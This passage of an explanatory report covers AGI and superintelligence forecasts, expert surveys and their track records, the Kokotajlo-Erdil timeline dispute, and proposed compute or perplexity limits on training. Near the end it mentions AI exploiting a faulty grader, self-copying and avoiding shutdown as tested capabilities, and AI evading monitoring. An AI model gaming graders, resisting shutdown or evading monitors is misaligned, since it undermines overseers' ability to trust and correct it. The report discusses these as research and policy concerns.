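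Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objects that inventors usually get a poor version of something before a good one. An early brain-like system would probably need far more computing power than the final version, so a company with a large cluster would get useful results first. He expects someone to automate large parts of AI research this way more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Developers could also combine the early version with language models or train it on human text, which would make progress more gradual.

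Greenblatt also doesn't think a new approach would develop quickly just because its core was simple. A 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, but they took many years to reach their present state. He also reads the history of board games differently. AlphaZero passed the best chess program within hours, but chess programs in general had taken decades to get from beginner to champion. For Go, he estimates that playing far better than the best human takes 30 to 300 times as much computing power as playing at a skilled level.

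Another critic added that evolution works in small steps, each of which has to be useful, so the brain's algorithm might consist of 20 separate innovations. AI might then improve gradually as researchers found them. But researchers who copy a finished brain may not find the parts in the order that evolution did. Someone who copied a modern steam engine one part at a time might have nothing that moved until the last part was in place.

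It is also unclear how much brains and transformers differ. Neuroskeptic (2026), in *Why Neuroscientists Should Take Transformers Seriously*, argues that transformers are the best available computational models of language and reasoning, and may be unrecognized models of brain function. If so, a brain-like method might add less than Byrnes expects. But few neurobiologists treat the transformer as a template for how the brain computes, and nobody understands the cortex well enough to settle the question.

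Greenblatt's objections are stronger than Byrnes's case for a jump from almost nothing to superintelligence, because new AI methods have generally been expensive and mediocre at first. In 2025, Greenblatt gave about a 3% chance that a small team with fewer than 32 high-end chips would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before anyone better equipped had built powerful AI. He thought a sudden advance worth two years of ordinary progress was more likely, giving a 10% chance that one would happen before AI could fully automate AI research and about a 20% chance that one would happen before extremely powerful superintelligence.

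His expectation of gradual progress doesn't depend on confidence in scaling. If AGI came before 2035, he thought it about 65% likely that language models would be the main route to fully automated AI research. He gave perhaps a 30% chance that superintelligence would come basically from scaling them, and said he was confused about this.

### Who is looking?

A few well-funded companies are pursuing alternatives. The figures below come from Transformer.

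| Company | Approach | Money raised | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs (LeCun) | World models that predict abstract summaries | Over $1 billion | Builds on Meta's robot experiments |
| Ineffable Intelligence (Silver) | Reinforcement learning without human data | Over $1 billion | No product; builds on AlphaZero |
| World Labs (Fei-Fei Li) | Generated three-dimensional worlds | $1 billion | Interactive video, with a weak grasp of physics |
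| Odyssey (Oliver Cameron) | World models | $310 million | Early models, which Cameron compares to GPT-2 |
| Unreasonable Labs (Cao) | Language models combined with symbolic reasoning | $13.5 million | A lattice design similar to one that Claude produced |

Together these companies have raised about $3.3 billion, only slightly more than the roughly $2.7 billion that Google paid in 2024, according to Huxiu, to license Character.AI's technology and bring back Shazeer and some of his team. The money is also a poor measure of scientific promise. In March, Alexandre LeBrun, the chief executive of AMI Labs, predicted that within six months every company would call itself a world-model company to raise funds.

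None of the results in the table comes close to frontier language models at general reasoning. The most impressive achievements behind these companies, AlphaZero and the robot that moved unfamiliar objects, came from DeepMind and Meta before the founders left. AlphaZero had exact rules and a clear result for every game, which a company trying to learn medicine or business from experience won't have. World Labs admits that models like its own show "what a viewer would see, not what is", so a generated city that looks perfect from above can become incoherent when someone tries to drive through it.

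Cameron's comparison of world models with GPT-2 gives a rough timeline. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and released ChatGPT in November 2022. If world models took the same amount of time, they would reach the equivalent of ChatGPT in about 2030. Progress could be faster because the chips already exist, or slower because first-person video of everyday tasks is much harder to collect than text.

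The large laboratories are already exploring new approaches, though Alexander assumed they would wait for scaling to fail. Google DeepMind announced work on large world simulators at the start of 2025, and Meta later hired Tim Brooks, who had been leading it. Microsoft is developing models that generate video-game environments. According to *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, Shazeer now leads architecture research at OpenAI, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has bet that someone will find an architecture that improves on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the recurrent networks before it.

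If a start-up succeeded, a large laboratory could probably catch up quickly by copying published work, hiring the people responsible or buying the company. OpenAI built its business on an architecture that Google had invented and published. The large laboratories' chips would give them a great advantage if the new approach needed as much computing power as Greenblatt expects. If Byrnes is right that a few graphics cards would be enough, the inventors could keep the method secret and wouldn't need a large laboratory.

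## Whose forecasts have held up?

Formulas like Alexander's are little help in predicting when a new approach will arrive, so many people rely on expert opinion instead. Experts disagree, but some made predictions whose dates have now passed.

### What researchers said about scaling

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, asked researchers how likely it was that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

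AAAI (2025) had 475 respondents, of whom 67% worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research. About a fifth were students. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Just over 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose robots and other AI with a body, so the 76% is probably a share of a smaller group particularly interested in AGI.

The society ran the study between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when reasoning models were new. Some respondents may have taken "current approaches" to mean bigger pretraining runs. The question also did not distinguish between extending the current method and replacing it, so someone who thought a transformer needed only a better memory could have answered "unlikely".

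Another question dealt more directly with the need for a new approach. Among those who answered on reasoning, 61.8% thought symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of an AI that reasoned at human level. Transformers have since proved famous theorems, but with the help of symbolic tools such as Lean, and nobody has a clear way to measure what percentage of such a system is symbolic.

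No later survey seems to have repeated the question about scaling. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, but they could favour that whether or not they think scaling is enough to reach superintelligence.

A 2012 survey suggests caution about experts' views on methods. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports that it asked which research approaches might contribute most to human-level AI. Cognitive science came first with 48%, ahead of neural networks (40%), faster hardware (37%) and large datasets (36%). The last three have driven most of the progress since then. The ranking was a poor guide to the next 14 years, though cognitive science may yet matter more, since human-level AI has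 not arrived.

### When experts expect AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey run from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The panel includes AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of human professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost. This standard is demanding but falls short of superintelligence, because the AI would not have to beat the best professionals.

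The median expert gave an 80% chance that such a system would exist before 2100. Assuming it would, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The experts also gave a 25% chance that it would arrive by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

These dates leave out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Multiplying the probabilities by 0.8 to account for it gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050, and the chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. The calculation is rough because it combines the medians of different questions.

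Anthropic polled its staff and American adults in August 2026 and published the results in *The AI expectations gap*. Among the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they differed mainly in how much more progress they expected.

The two surveys conflict less than they appear to. An AI could make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize and still be worse than most accountants at accounting. The institute also finished its survey months before AI solved a Millennium problem. Anthropic ran its survey in August, when some of its staff could already use stronger models than the public had seen.

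### How wording and selection shape the answers

In the largest survey of AI researchers, the forecasts depended heavily on how the question was worded. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) questioned 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the 50% date was 2116.

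The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) attributes the later date for full automation to the need for economic deployment as well as capability. However, the survey told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both questions. Occupations consist of tasks, so the dates for automating each should have been close. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled forecast and reacted to what each question brought to mind.

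According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, respondents to the same survey gave a 25% chance of AI doing every task by the early 2030s but only a 5% chance of AI doing an AI researcher's job by 2033. These forecasts are also inconsistent, because an AI that could do every task could do that job. Sarma and colleagues note that even when the definition stays the same, the way a question is framed can move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

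The Forecasting Research Institute asks its panellists when most of them will agree that AGI exists, so a forecaster who expects AGI in 2035 might answer 2040 if they expect colleagues to deny it until then. The institute had already revised an earlier report on the panel, *Introducing LEAP*, after readers noticed that it presented forecasts of how many panellists would agree as if they were ordinary probabilities.

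Survey results also depend on who is surveyed. In *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University says that people who are very optimistic about present techniques are more likely to join the companies developing them. That alone could explain much of the gap between company staff and academics, even if nobody's job influenced their opinion. Staff at AI companies also have money and reputations at stake and see evidence that outsiders don't, and a survey can't separate these explanations.

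### The record on AI's abilities

*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines* (Hadshar, 2023) describes a four-month tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. According to Williams, the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The experts' forecast was somewhat better, at 8.6%.

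Forecasts about research mathematics were worse. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median date for AI solving a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium problem, was about 2054. AI did this in less than two years, though Todd had given it only a 7% chance of doing so by the end of 2027.

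The table compares other forecasts with what happened. The first four come from 421 people who answered a survey by the website AI Digest around the start of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives their results.

| What people forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Score on SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs), end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
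| Score on Cybench (cybersecurity contests), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 (Todd's own forecast) | 32% | 94% by September |
| METR time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 (expert panel) | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May |

Todd concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, that AI experts had underestimated it by less, and that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. He suggests that anyone who read the leaders' "six months" as six to 18 months would have forecast well.

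He attributes his errors partly to the shape of benchmark curves. On a difficult benchmark, a rise from 2% to 4% may represent as much progress as a later rise from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings. Someone who sees the first rise and expects another two percentage points will greatly underestimate later progress. He also wasn't sure in early 2025 that the faster progress of the previous year would continue, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one.

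Todd's ranking covers only 18 months, in which AI progressed unusually fast, so anyone who tended to give high numbers would have scored well. The evidence from earlier periods is more mixed. In 2023, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked a 2016 survey of 352 researchers on 32 milestones and judged that they had got the pace of progress "just right". But the AI blog Planned Obsolescence found that language models surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023. The two assessments differ partly because they cover different questions.

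People on all sides also tend to be overconfident. Carlini (2025), in *Forecasting AI 2025 Update*, asked people for ranges they were 90% confident would contain the answer. On a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at most half of them could contain the answer.

### Claims that have come due

Daniel Kokotajlo has one of the best records on the optimistic side. In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he wrote a scenario of AI development up to 2026. He anticipated models that reason in written steps, training runs costing $100 million and sweeping controls on chip exports. Williams says the scenario has held up surprisingly well. But a scenario is harder to score than a set of probabilities, because a reader can give more weight to the parts that came true.

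*AI 2027*, which he and his colleagues published in April 2025, was more specific. Todd cites their own estimate that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. At a steady rate in that range, an event it placed in December 2027 would happen between spring 2028 and early 2029. The scenario underestimated how much AI companies would earn. It had the largest one earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

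Other optimists have missed by years. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person could do within twenty years. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Hinton has since admitted his job predictions were wrong. In April 2024 Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than the smartest human within two years, but no model fitted that description in April 2026.

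Amodei predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That was much too early for the software industry as a whole, though AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. His remark that AGI "could come as early as 2026", which Barfield quotes, is harder to call wrong, because he said only that it was possible.

Sceptics' forecasts have been least accurate when they named something AI would not do. In January 2022 LeCun said that no model trained only on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. By 2023 chatbots were correctly answering questions like what happens to the object. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, forecast the kind of mathematical breakthrough that came in 2026. According to Todd, Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

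Predictions that the AI business would collapse have not fared well either. Luu's *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been* reviews the record of a widely cited critic of the industry. In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company", but its revenue grew 22% in 2025 and 30% in the first half of 2026. Luu has been critical of futurists too, finding in 2022 that well-known ones were generally wrong in both their reasoning and their results.

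Marcus did better on AGI itself. He explicitly contradicted Musk and correctly predicted that it would not arrive in 2025. His best-known warning, the March 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", was wrong about how capable AI would become but partly right about pretraining.

LeCun's mistake about the table shows why claims about tasks and claims about methods should be scored separately. He was wrong that text could not teach a model one piece of everyday physics. That makes his judgement of what language models can learn less trustworthy, but it doesn't refute his claim that they will never reach human-level intelligence. Amodei's opposing claim, that present methods will get there with ordinary engineering, also can't begin to fail until 2027 or 2028. LeCun also predicts that a new architecture will displace language models by 2030.

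### Does a good record support a forecast of superintelligence?

Suppose one person expects AI to improve quickly at everything and soon become superintelligent. A second expects quick progress on work that software can check, but little on work that takes judgement. A third expects slow progress everywhere. If the first two had each given AI a 50% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025 and the third had given it 2.3%, the gold medal would multiply the odds of each of the first two views against the third by about 22. It would not help us choose between the first two, and neither would a hundred more correct forecasts about mathematics and programming, as long as both people had made them.

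Forecasters with different timelines often disagree less about how fast benchmark scores will rise than about what those scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who expects full automation to take much longer. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected AI to surpass humans at every task by 2030 made predictions for 2025 that were about as accurate as those of people who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could be chance.

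Evidence beyond benchmarks is mixed. Revenue suggests that AI became useful to customers faster than even this unusually optimistic group expected. But Todd notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on employment or economic output by now. Someone who expected AI to transform the economy early would have been wrong about that, despite being right about nearly every benchmark.

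Forecasts of superintelligence have no track record. Sarma and colleagues name the lack of resolved forecasts as one of the field's main weaknesses, since nobody can check whether events that forecasters call 30% likely happen 30% of the time. The failed predictions of Simon and Musk don't show how accurate later forecasts will be, because until an AI matches people at everything, every prediction that one will do so by a given date must fail when that date passes, whether the real date is next year or next century.

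## What does the disagreement reveal?

Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil have argued about AI timelines since at least November 2023, when their forecasts differed by a factor of about ten, as Erdil recalls in Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*. When Patel brought them together again in November 2026, he expected a debate but found that they agreed on far more than he had thought. Kokotajlo thinks there is a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Erdil puts the chance at about 20%. Because they are forecasting the same event by the same date, the gap between their estimates shows how much they still disagree once the terms are fixed.

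### Where the gap comes from

The forecast has two parts. AI has to take over AI research in time, and the automated research then has to speed up enough to produce superintelligence:

P(explosion before 2029) = P(automation in time) × P(takeoff, given automation)

Kokotajlo thinks full automation is slightly more likely than not in 2027, and expects progress to accelerate a lot afterwards. Erdil says they disagree mainly about a takeoff driven by better software alone, which might compress ten years of progress into six months. He thinks there is too little evidence to be very confident in such a takeoff.

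Neither man put numbers on the two parts, but an example shows how much the takeoff could matter. Someone who gave automation 75% and takeoff 70% would arrive at 53% overall, while someone who gave automation the same 75% but takeoff only 27% would arrive at 20%. In the earlier formula for self-improvement, these two people would disagree about whether extra research effort outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas when the supply of chips is fixed, and nobody has measured that well.

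This also helps explain why Erdil can put a 20% chance on an explosion before 2029 and still have a median date of 2040 for full automation. If an explosion would bring full automation, his figures imply a chance of roughly 10% a year until 2029 and only about 4% a year after that. That forecast is sensible for someone who thinks the loop will either lead to an explosion soon or meet obstacles that take many years to overcome.

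Erdil would move from 20% to 50% if he saw evidence four times as likely in a world heading for an explosion as in one that isn't, because that would raise his odds from one to four to even. Both men consider the gap small compared with what is at stake. They agree that society needs a plan and doesn't have one, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if superintelligence will require a global treaty.

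They differ on whether to pause now, which Erdil thinks is too early. Suppose a measure costs 1 unit and would prevent 10 units of harm if an explosion comes. Its expected benefit is 2 units if the chance of an explosion is 20% and 5 units if it is 50%, so both men should favour it. If it would prevent only 4 units of harm, the expected benefits fall to 0.8 and 2 units, and only Kokotajlo, who gives the higher chance, should favour it. Cheap precautions such as better monitoring are like the first measure, and an expensive pause could be like the second.

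The two also disagree about how much it means that current AIs are mostly nice to people. Kokotajlo expects humans to lose control within a couple of years unless companies slow down substantially. Someone could accept his timeline without expecting humans to lose control, or could expect that loss of control to take decades.

### Do they mean different things?

Some disputes arise because people define terms differently. Sarma and colleagues call *AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo co-wrote, the most detailed public statement of the "scaling maximalist" position. But they include AI-assisted research in that position, and Kokotajlo expects such research to remove weaknesses in current models. If LeCun counted the result of that research as a new approach, Kokotajlo's forecast would not contradict LeCun's claim that scaling language models is insufficient.

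Narayanan and Kapoor define AGI as a property of a system together with its environment, so a laboratory can't finish building it by making a language model bigger. The system would also need feedback from the real world, which takes time. Someone who defines AGI by what a model can do in a test could therefore announce its arrival years before Narayanan and Kapoor would.

But fixing the definitions doesn't remove the disagreement, as Kokotajlo and Erdil show. Sarma and colleagues also observe that people with similar training, working in the same organisation with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

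### Do they trust different evidence?

A reader of Patel's essay on self-improvement asked whether Patel had a real job in which he used AI all day. The reader did, and said "this is not what I am seeing at all". Patel accepted most of the observation. The reader's experience is good evidence about today's office work, but Patel's forecast depends on progress in mathematics and AI research.

Personal experience can also mislead. Sarma and colleagues cite a METR trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with the AI tools of early 2025 but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Those tools are long out of date, but the mistake is a reason to distrust both enthusiasts' and sceptics' impressions of productivity.

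The gap between Kokotajlo and Erdil is hard to explain by how they weigh different evidence. Both reason from theoretical models of how research turns into progress, and neither bases his forecast mainly on how AI performs in offices. Erdil has also changed his mind in response to results, saying in 2025 that he had been too pessimistic about mathematics in the 2023 discussion.

Erdil is probably more inclined than Kokotajlo to expect obstacles nobody has noticed yet. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* describes an earlier discussion in which his colleague Matthew Barnett thought only a few major gaps remained, such as agency, and that more computing power and reinforcement learning might close them fairly soon. Erdil suspected that closing those gaps would reveal others. Benchmarks can't settle this because researchers can't write tests for obstacles they haven't thought of.

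### How often does drastic change happen?

Williams accepts nearly all the evidence that believers in imminent superintelligence cite, including the Riemann proof, METR's study of Anthropic and the believers' forecasting record. He still leans towards scepticism. One of his reasons is that extraordinary events are rare, so a claim that the largest and fastest transformation in history will happen within a few years should start with a low probability.

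People's initial estimates can affect their conclusions more than any argument that follows. Suppose two people agree that a piece of evidence is 20 times as likely if superintelligence is near as it is if superintelligence is far away. Someone who initially saw a 1% chance that it is near should move to about 17%, while someone who started at 20% should move to about 83%.

The right starting estimate is hard to determine. If farming and industry are the only comparable transformations of the past 10,000 years, the chance of another beginning in a randomly chosen three-year period is about one in 1,700. But the present isn't a randomly chosen period, because people are now spending hundreds of billions of dollars on building AI.

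Williams doesn't treat rarity as decisive. He says none of the sceptical arguments he knows is conclusive, so sceptics must accept that the believers could be right, and that this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions. A 17% chance of superintelligence within a few years would justify a great deal of preparation.

Not all sceptics simply find drastic change hard to believe. Erdil, for example, doubts one mechanism but still gives a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion in about two years.

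### Who can see the evidence?

People inside AI companies sometimes learn of important results long before anyone else. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) describes a night in mid-2023 when an OpenAI project called RLSlow produced the first results that made him confident the company could scale the training of reasoning models. He and a colleague stayed at the office, trying to absorb the idea that they would see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves" in their lifetimes. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024. For more than a year before that, outsiders could reasonably have thought that progress depended on pretraining alone, while Pachocki had good evidence that it didn't.

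Access does not explain the whole disagreement, however. If it did, insiders would agree with one another and expect superintelligence sooner than outsiders do. But Erdil works at Google DeepMind, while Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and works at a small non-profit. METR's staff saw evidence that Anthropic later redacted, but both they and Anthropic's researchers remained unsure how to interpret it.

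More disclosure would still help, because some disputed quantities are unpublished. Anthropic proposed in September that laboratories report how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people can oversee and stop AI agents, and how each laboratory divides its computing power. The last of these could narrow the dispute over takeoff, since it would show how many chips go into experiments. But a rising share of automated research would not necessarily mean faster progress. Sarma and colleagues point out that companies might need ever more automation just to keep progress at its present pace.

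### Who gains from each forecast?

A forecast of imminent superintelligence helps an AI company justify its valuation and raise money. Sarma and colleagues note that the companies' enormous spending partly reflects fear of falling behind a competitor, so it isn't clear independent evidence that they believe the forecast. A company that thought superintelligence unlikely might still spend heavily in case a rival built it.

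Their critics have interests too. LeCun and Silver have each raised more than $1 billion for companies whose appeal depends on language models being insufficient. Marcus and Sutton have defended their views of intelligence for decades, and their reputations would suffer if scaled-up transformers made those views irrelevant. Kokotajlo has built an organisation and a public reputation on forecasting short timelines. But when he left OpenAI, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, even though he believed refusing would cost him most of his family's wealth.

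Erdil's interests are harder to interpret. According to Mowshowitz's *You Better Mechanize*, Erdil worked at Epoch AI before co-founding Mechanize, a start-up that aims to help automate labour. Its investors would presumably prefer automation to come soon, yet in 2025 he told Patel that he did not expect AI to be able to do everything a remote worker does until around 2045. But someone speeding up automation might find it comforting to believe that no sudden and dangerous explosion is near.

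Motives don't make an argument wrong. Anyone can check Naam's arithmetic or Patel's reasoning about mathematics without knowing what either man stands to gain. Incentives matter more when a claim rests on testimony, such as an Anthropic employee's estimate of how much AI speeds up their work. They also matter when a company influences a test of its own models. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions, but the mathematicians who contributed problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced o3's score.

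Claims that go against the speaker's interests deserve more trust. When Pachocki published OpenAI's loss curve, he acknowledged that it gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. But publishing it also advertised how quickly OpenAI was improving, so it was only partly against the company's interests.

### What happens when opponents talk?

In July 2025, members of the *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* teams attended a two-day workshop to find strongly held disagreements about the near future, but found none. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher, then helped both teams write *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Asterisk published that November. It sets out 11 points of agreement.

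The teams agreed to define "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper, and can learn and adapt at least as well as the best humans. They agreed that AI would be a normal technology until strong AGI arrived, and that its arrival within a decade would not be normal at all. They thought AI might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but none of them would be much surprised if it still couldn't reliably book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029.

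They agreed on policies including independent audits, whistleblower protections and keeping current AIs from controlling critical systems. They also agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous and that governments should watch for one. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect self-improvement to lead to superintelligence, because real-world obstacles would remain. They conceded that if AI did achieve superintelligence, their whole thesis would be more likely to be wrong.

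A year later, the two teams no longer agree on some of these points. Both had said that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and Kokotajlo's median forecast at the time was 2030. He now expects superintelligence in 2027. In the autumn of 2026, AI mastered ARC-AGI-3, one of the benchmarks both teams had thought it might master by 2027 or 2028. That need not change Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because they had already said that benchmark scores are weak evidence of how easily AI can replace people at work. The policy agreements are more durable because they were meant to make sense under either forecast.

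In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor explain why it is hard to find a middle ground between the two outlooks, or to understand one while committed to the other. A structured experiment suggests they are right. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group, all experts in the field, put the chance at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

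*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) describes a study in which participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. One of the best questions was whether independent evaluators would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to close only about one point of the 20-percentage-point gap between the two groups. Neither group moved much towards the other during the study.

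The study shows that opponents can understand each other's arguments, agree on what to watch for and still expect to disagree afterwards. One reason was that the concerned group put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments, and no single event tests every step. The study was about catastrophe, so it can't show how people would respond to evidence about scaling.

Events have changed forecasts more than discussion has. Kokotajlo's median for strong AGI was 2028 when *AI 2027* came out, slipped to 2030 within months, and then moved earlier after the advances of 2026. Erdil's dates have moved earlier too. He previously gave 2045 for the automation of remote work and now gives 2040 for full automation. Yet Kokotajlo's date is about one year away and Erdil's about 13, so relative to the time remaining, they are at least as far apart as in 2023.

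Their predictions for 2027 will provide another test. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AIs that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and robots that can fold laundry at roughly human speed. If Kokotajlo is wrong, that will be only modest evidence against his view, because he thinks full automation of AI research that year is just slightly more likely than not.

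Other researchers have looked for policies that don't depend on who is right. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue that people will need institutions in which they keep real influence alongside AI, and enough stability between rival powers to build those institutions. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) doubts that AI safety debates should centre on whether self-improvement is near and whether to prevent it by slowing AI down. But the choice of how to slow AI down depends on what drives its progress.

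### Limiting chips or limiting ideas

If progress comes mainly from computing power, governments can limit it. A few companies make the most advanced chips, and large data centres are hard to hide. Ideas are harder to contain because employees change jobs and a method can fit in a short paper. Anthropic redacted METR's report partly for this reason.

Suppose governments had capped training runs at 10^26 operations in 2026. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then by 2029 a developer could get the same result with a 27th of the computing power, and the cap would have to fall to about 4 × 10^24 to have the same effect. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, the cap would have to fall to about 5 × 10^23. Each reduction would bring more companies and universities under the rule.

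A limit on chips would also slow the search for ideas, because researchers need chips for experiments. In Tadepalli's model, halving the computing power available for research slows software progress by about 27%. The effect would be much smaller if the missing idea resembled Byrnes's brain-like algorithm, which he thinks could eventually run on a single gaming graphics card.

### The dispute over perplexity

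Pachocki proposed a limit on how low a model's perplexity can go. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the model's pretraining loss, and measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. At a loss of 0.76 it is about 2.1, as if the model were choosing between roughly two equally likely tokens. Better algorithms and bigger computers both lower perplexity, so a company couldn't evade the limit by becoming more efficient. Mowshowitz quotes a commentator, Tenobrus, who considers this much better than limiting computing power alone.

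Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. One possible milestone is a successor to today's method of monitoring a model's written reasoning. He expects current auditing methods to get worse as models improve. Developers may have little time to agree, because the loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months at the recent rate that Cotra and Denain calculated, compared with nearly three years at the 2022 to 2025 rate.

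Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how far AI may surpass people, with safeguards required before each step up. In October, The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* had described how Altman took employees through three proposals for pacing AI. The article predicted that getting every frontier developer to agree on one would be difficult.

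Kaplan shares the aim of avoiding self-improvement without human oversight, but doubts that perplexity is the right basis for a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) sets out his three objections:

- Pretraining loss leaves out what models gain from reinforcement learning.
- A company can change the number by altering its training mix or the format of the test.
- A limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

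Kaplan warns that the last "may be a more dangerous path", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Reinforcement learning can teach a model to exploit a faulty grader, as Cursor found with Composer.

The companies' figures aren't comparable either, because each tests its models on its own private code. Even on a shared test, loss per token would depend on how each company splits text into tokens. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. If two models predict a file equally well, with a total loss of 760, the one that splits the file into 1,000 tokens has a loss of 0.76 per token. The one that splits it into 1,100 has a loss of 0.69, which is inside the range where Pachocki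 expects new transformative capabilities. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would fix this problem, but not the other two ways of changing the number.

The technical objections stem from a dispute about where capabilities come from. If Pachocki is right that they come mainly from better prediction, limiting prediction would limit nearly all of them. Kaplan's examples of models with equal losses and very different abilities suggest that such a limit would leave many capabilities unrestricted. Pachocki's phrase "other measurements" is compatible with both views. Kaplan wants to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. He also wants outside evaluators inside the laboratories, while neither of OpenAI's essays names anyone to verify the limits.

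A perplexity limit would not apply to a system like LeCun's, which doesn't predict tokens and so has no comparable score. If superintelligence requires a new approach, regulators who track perplexity could miss its arrival. Measuring how much AI speeds up research would at least give them warning if AI were helping to find that approach.
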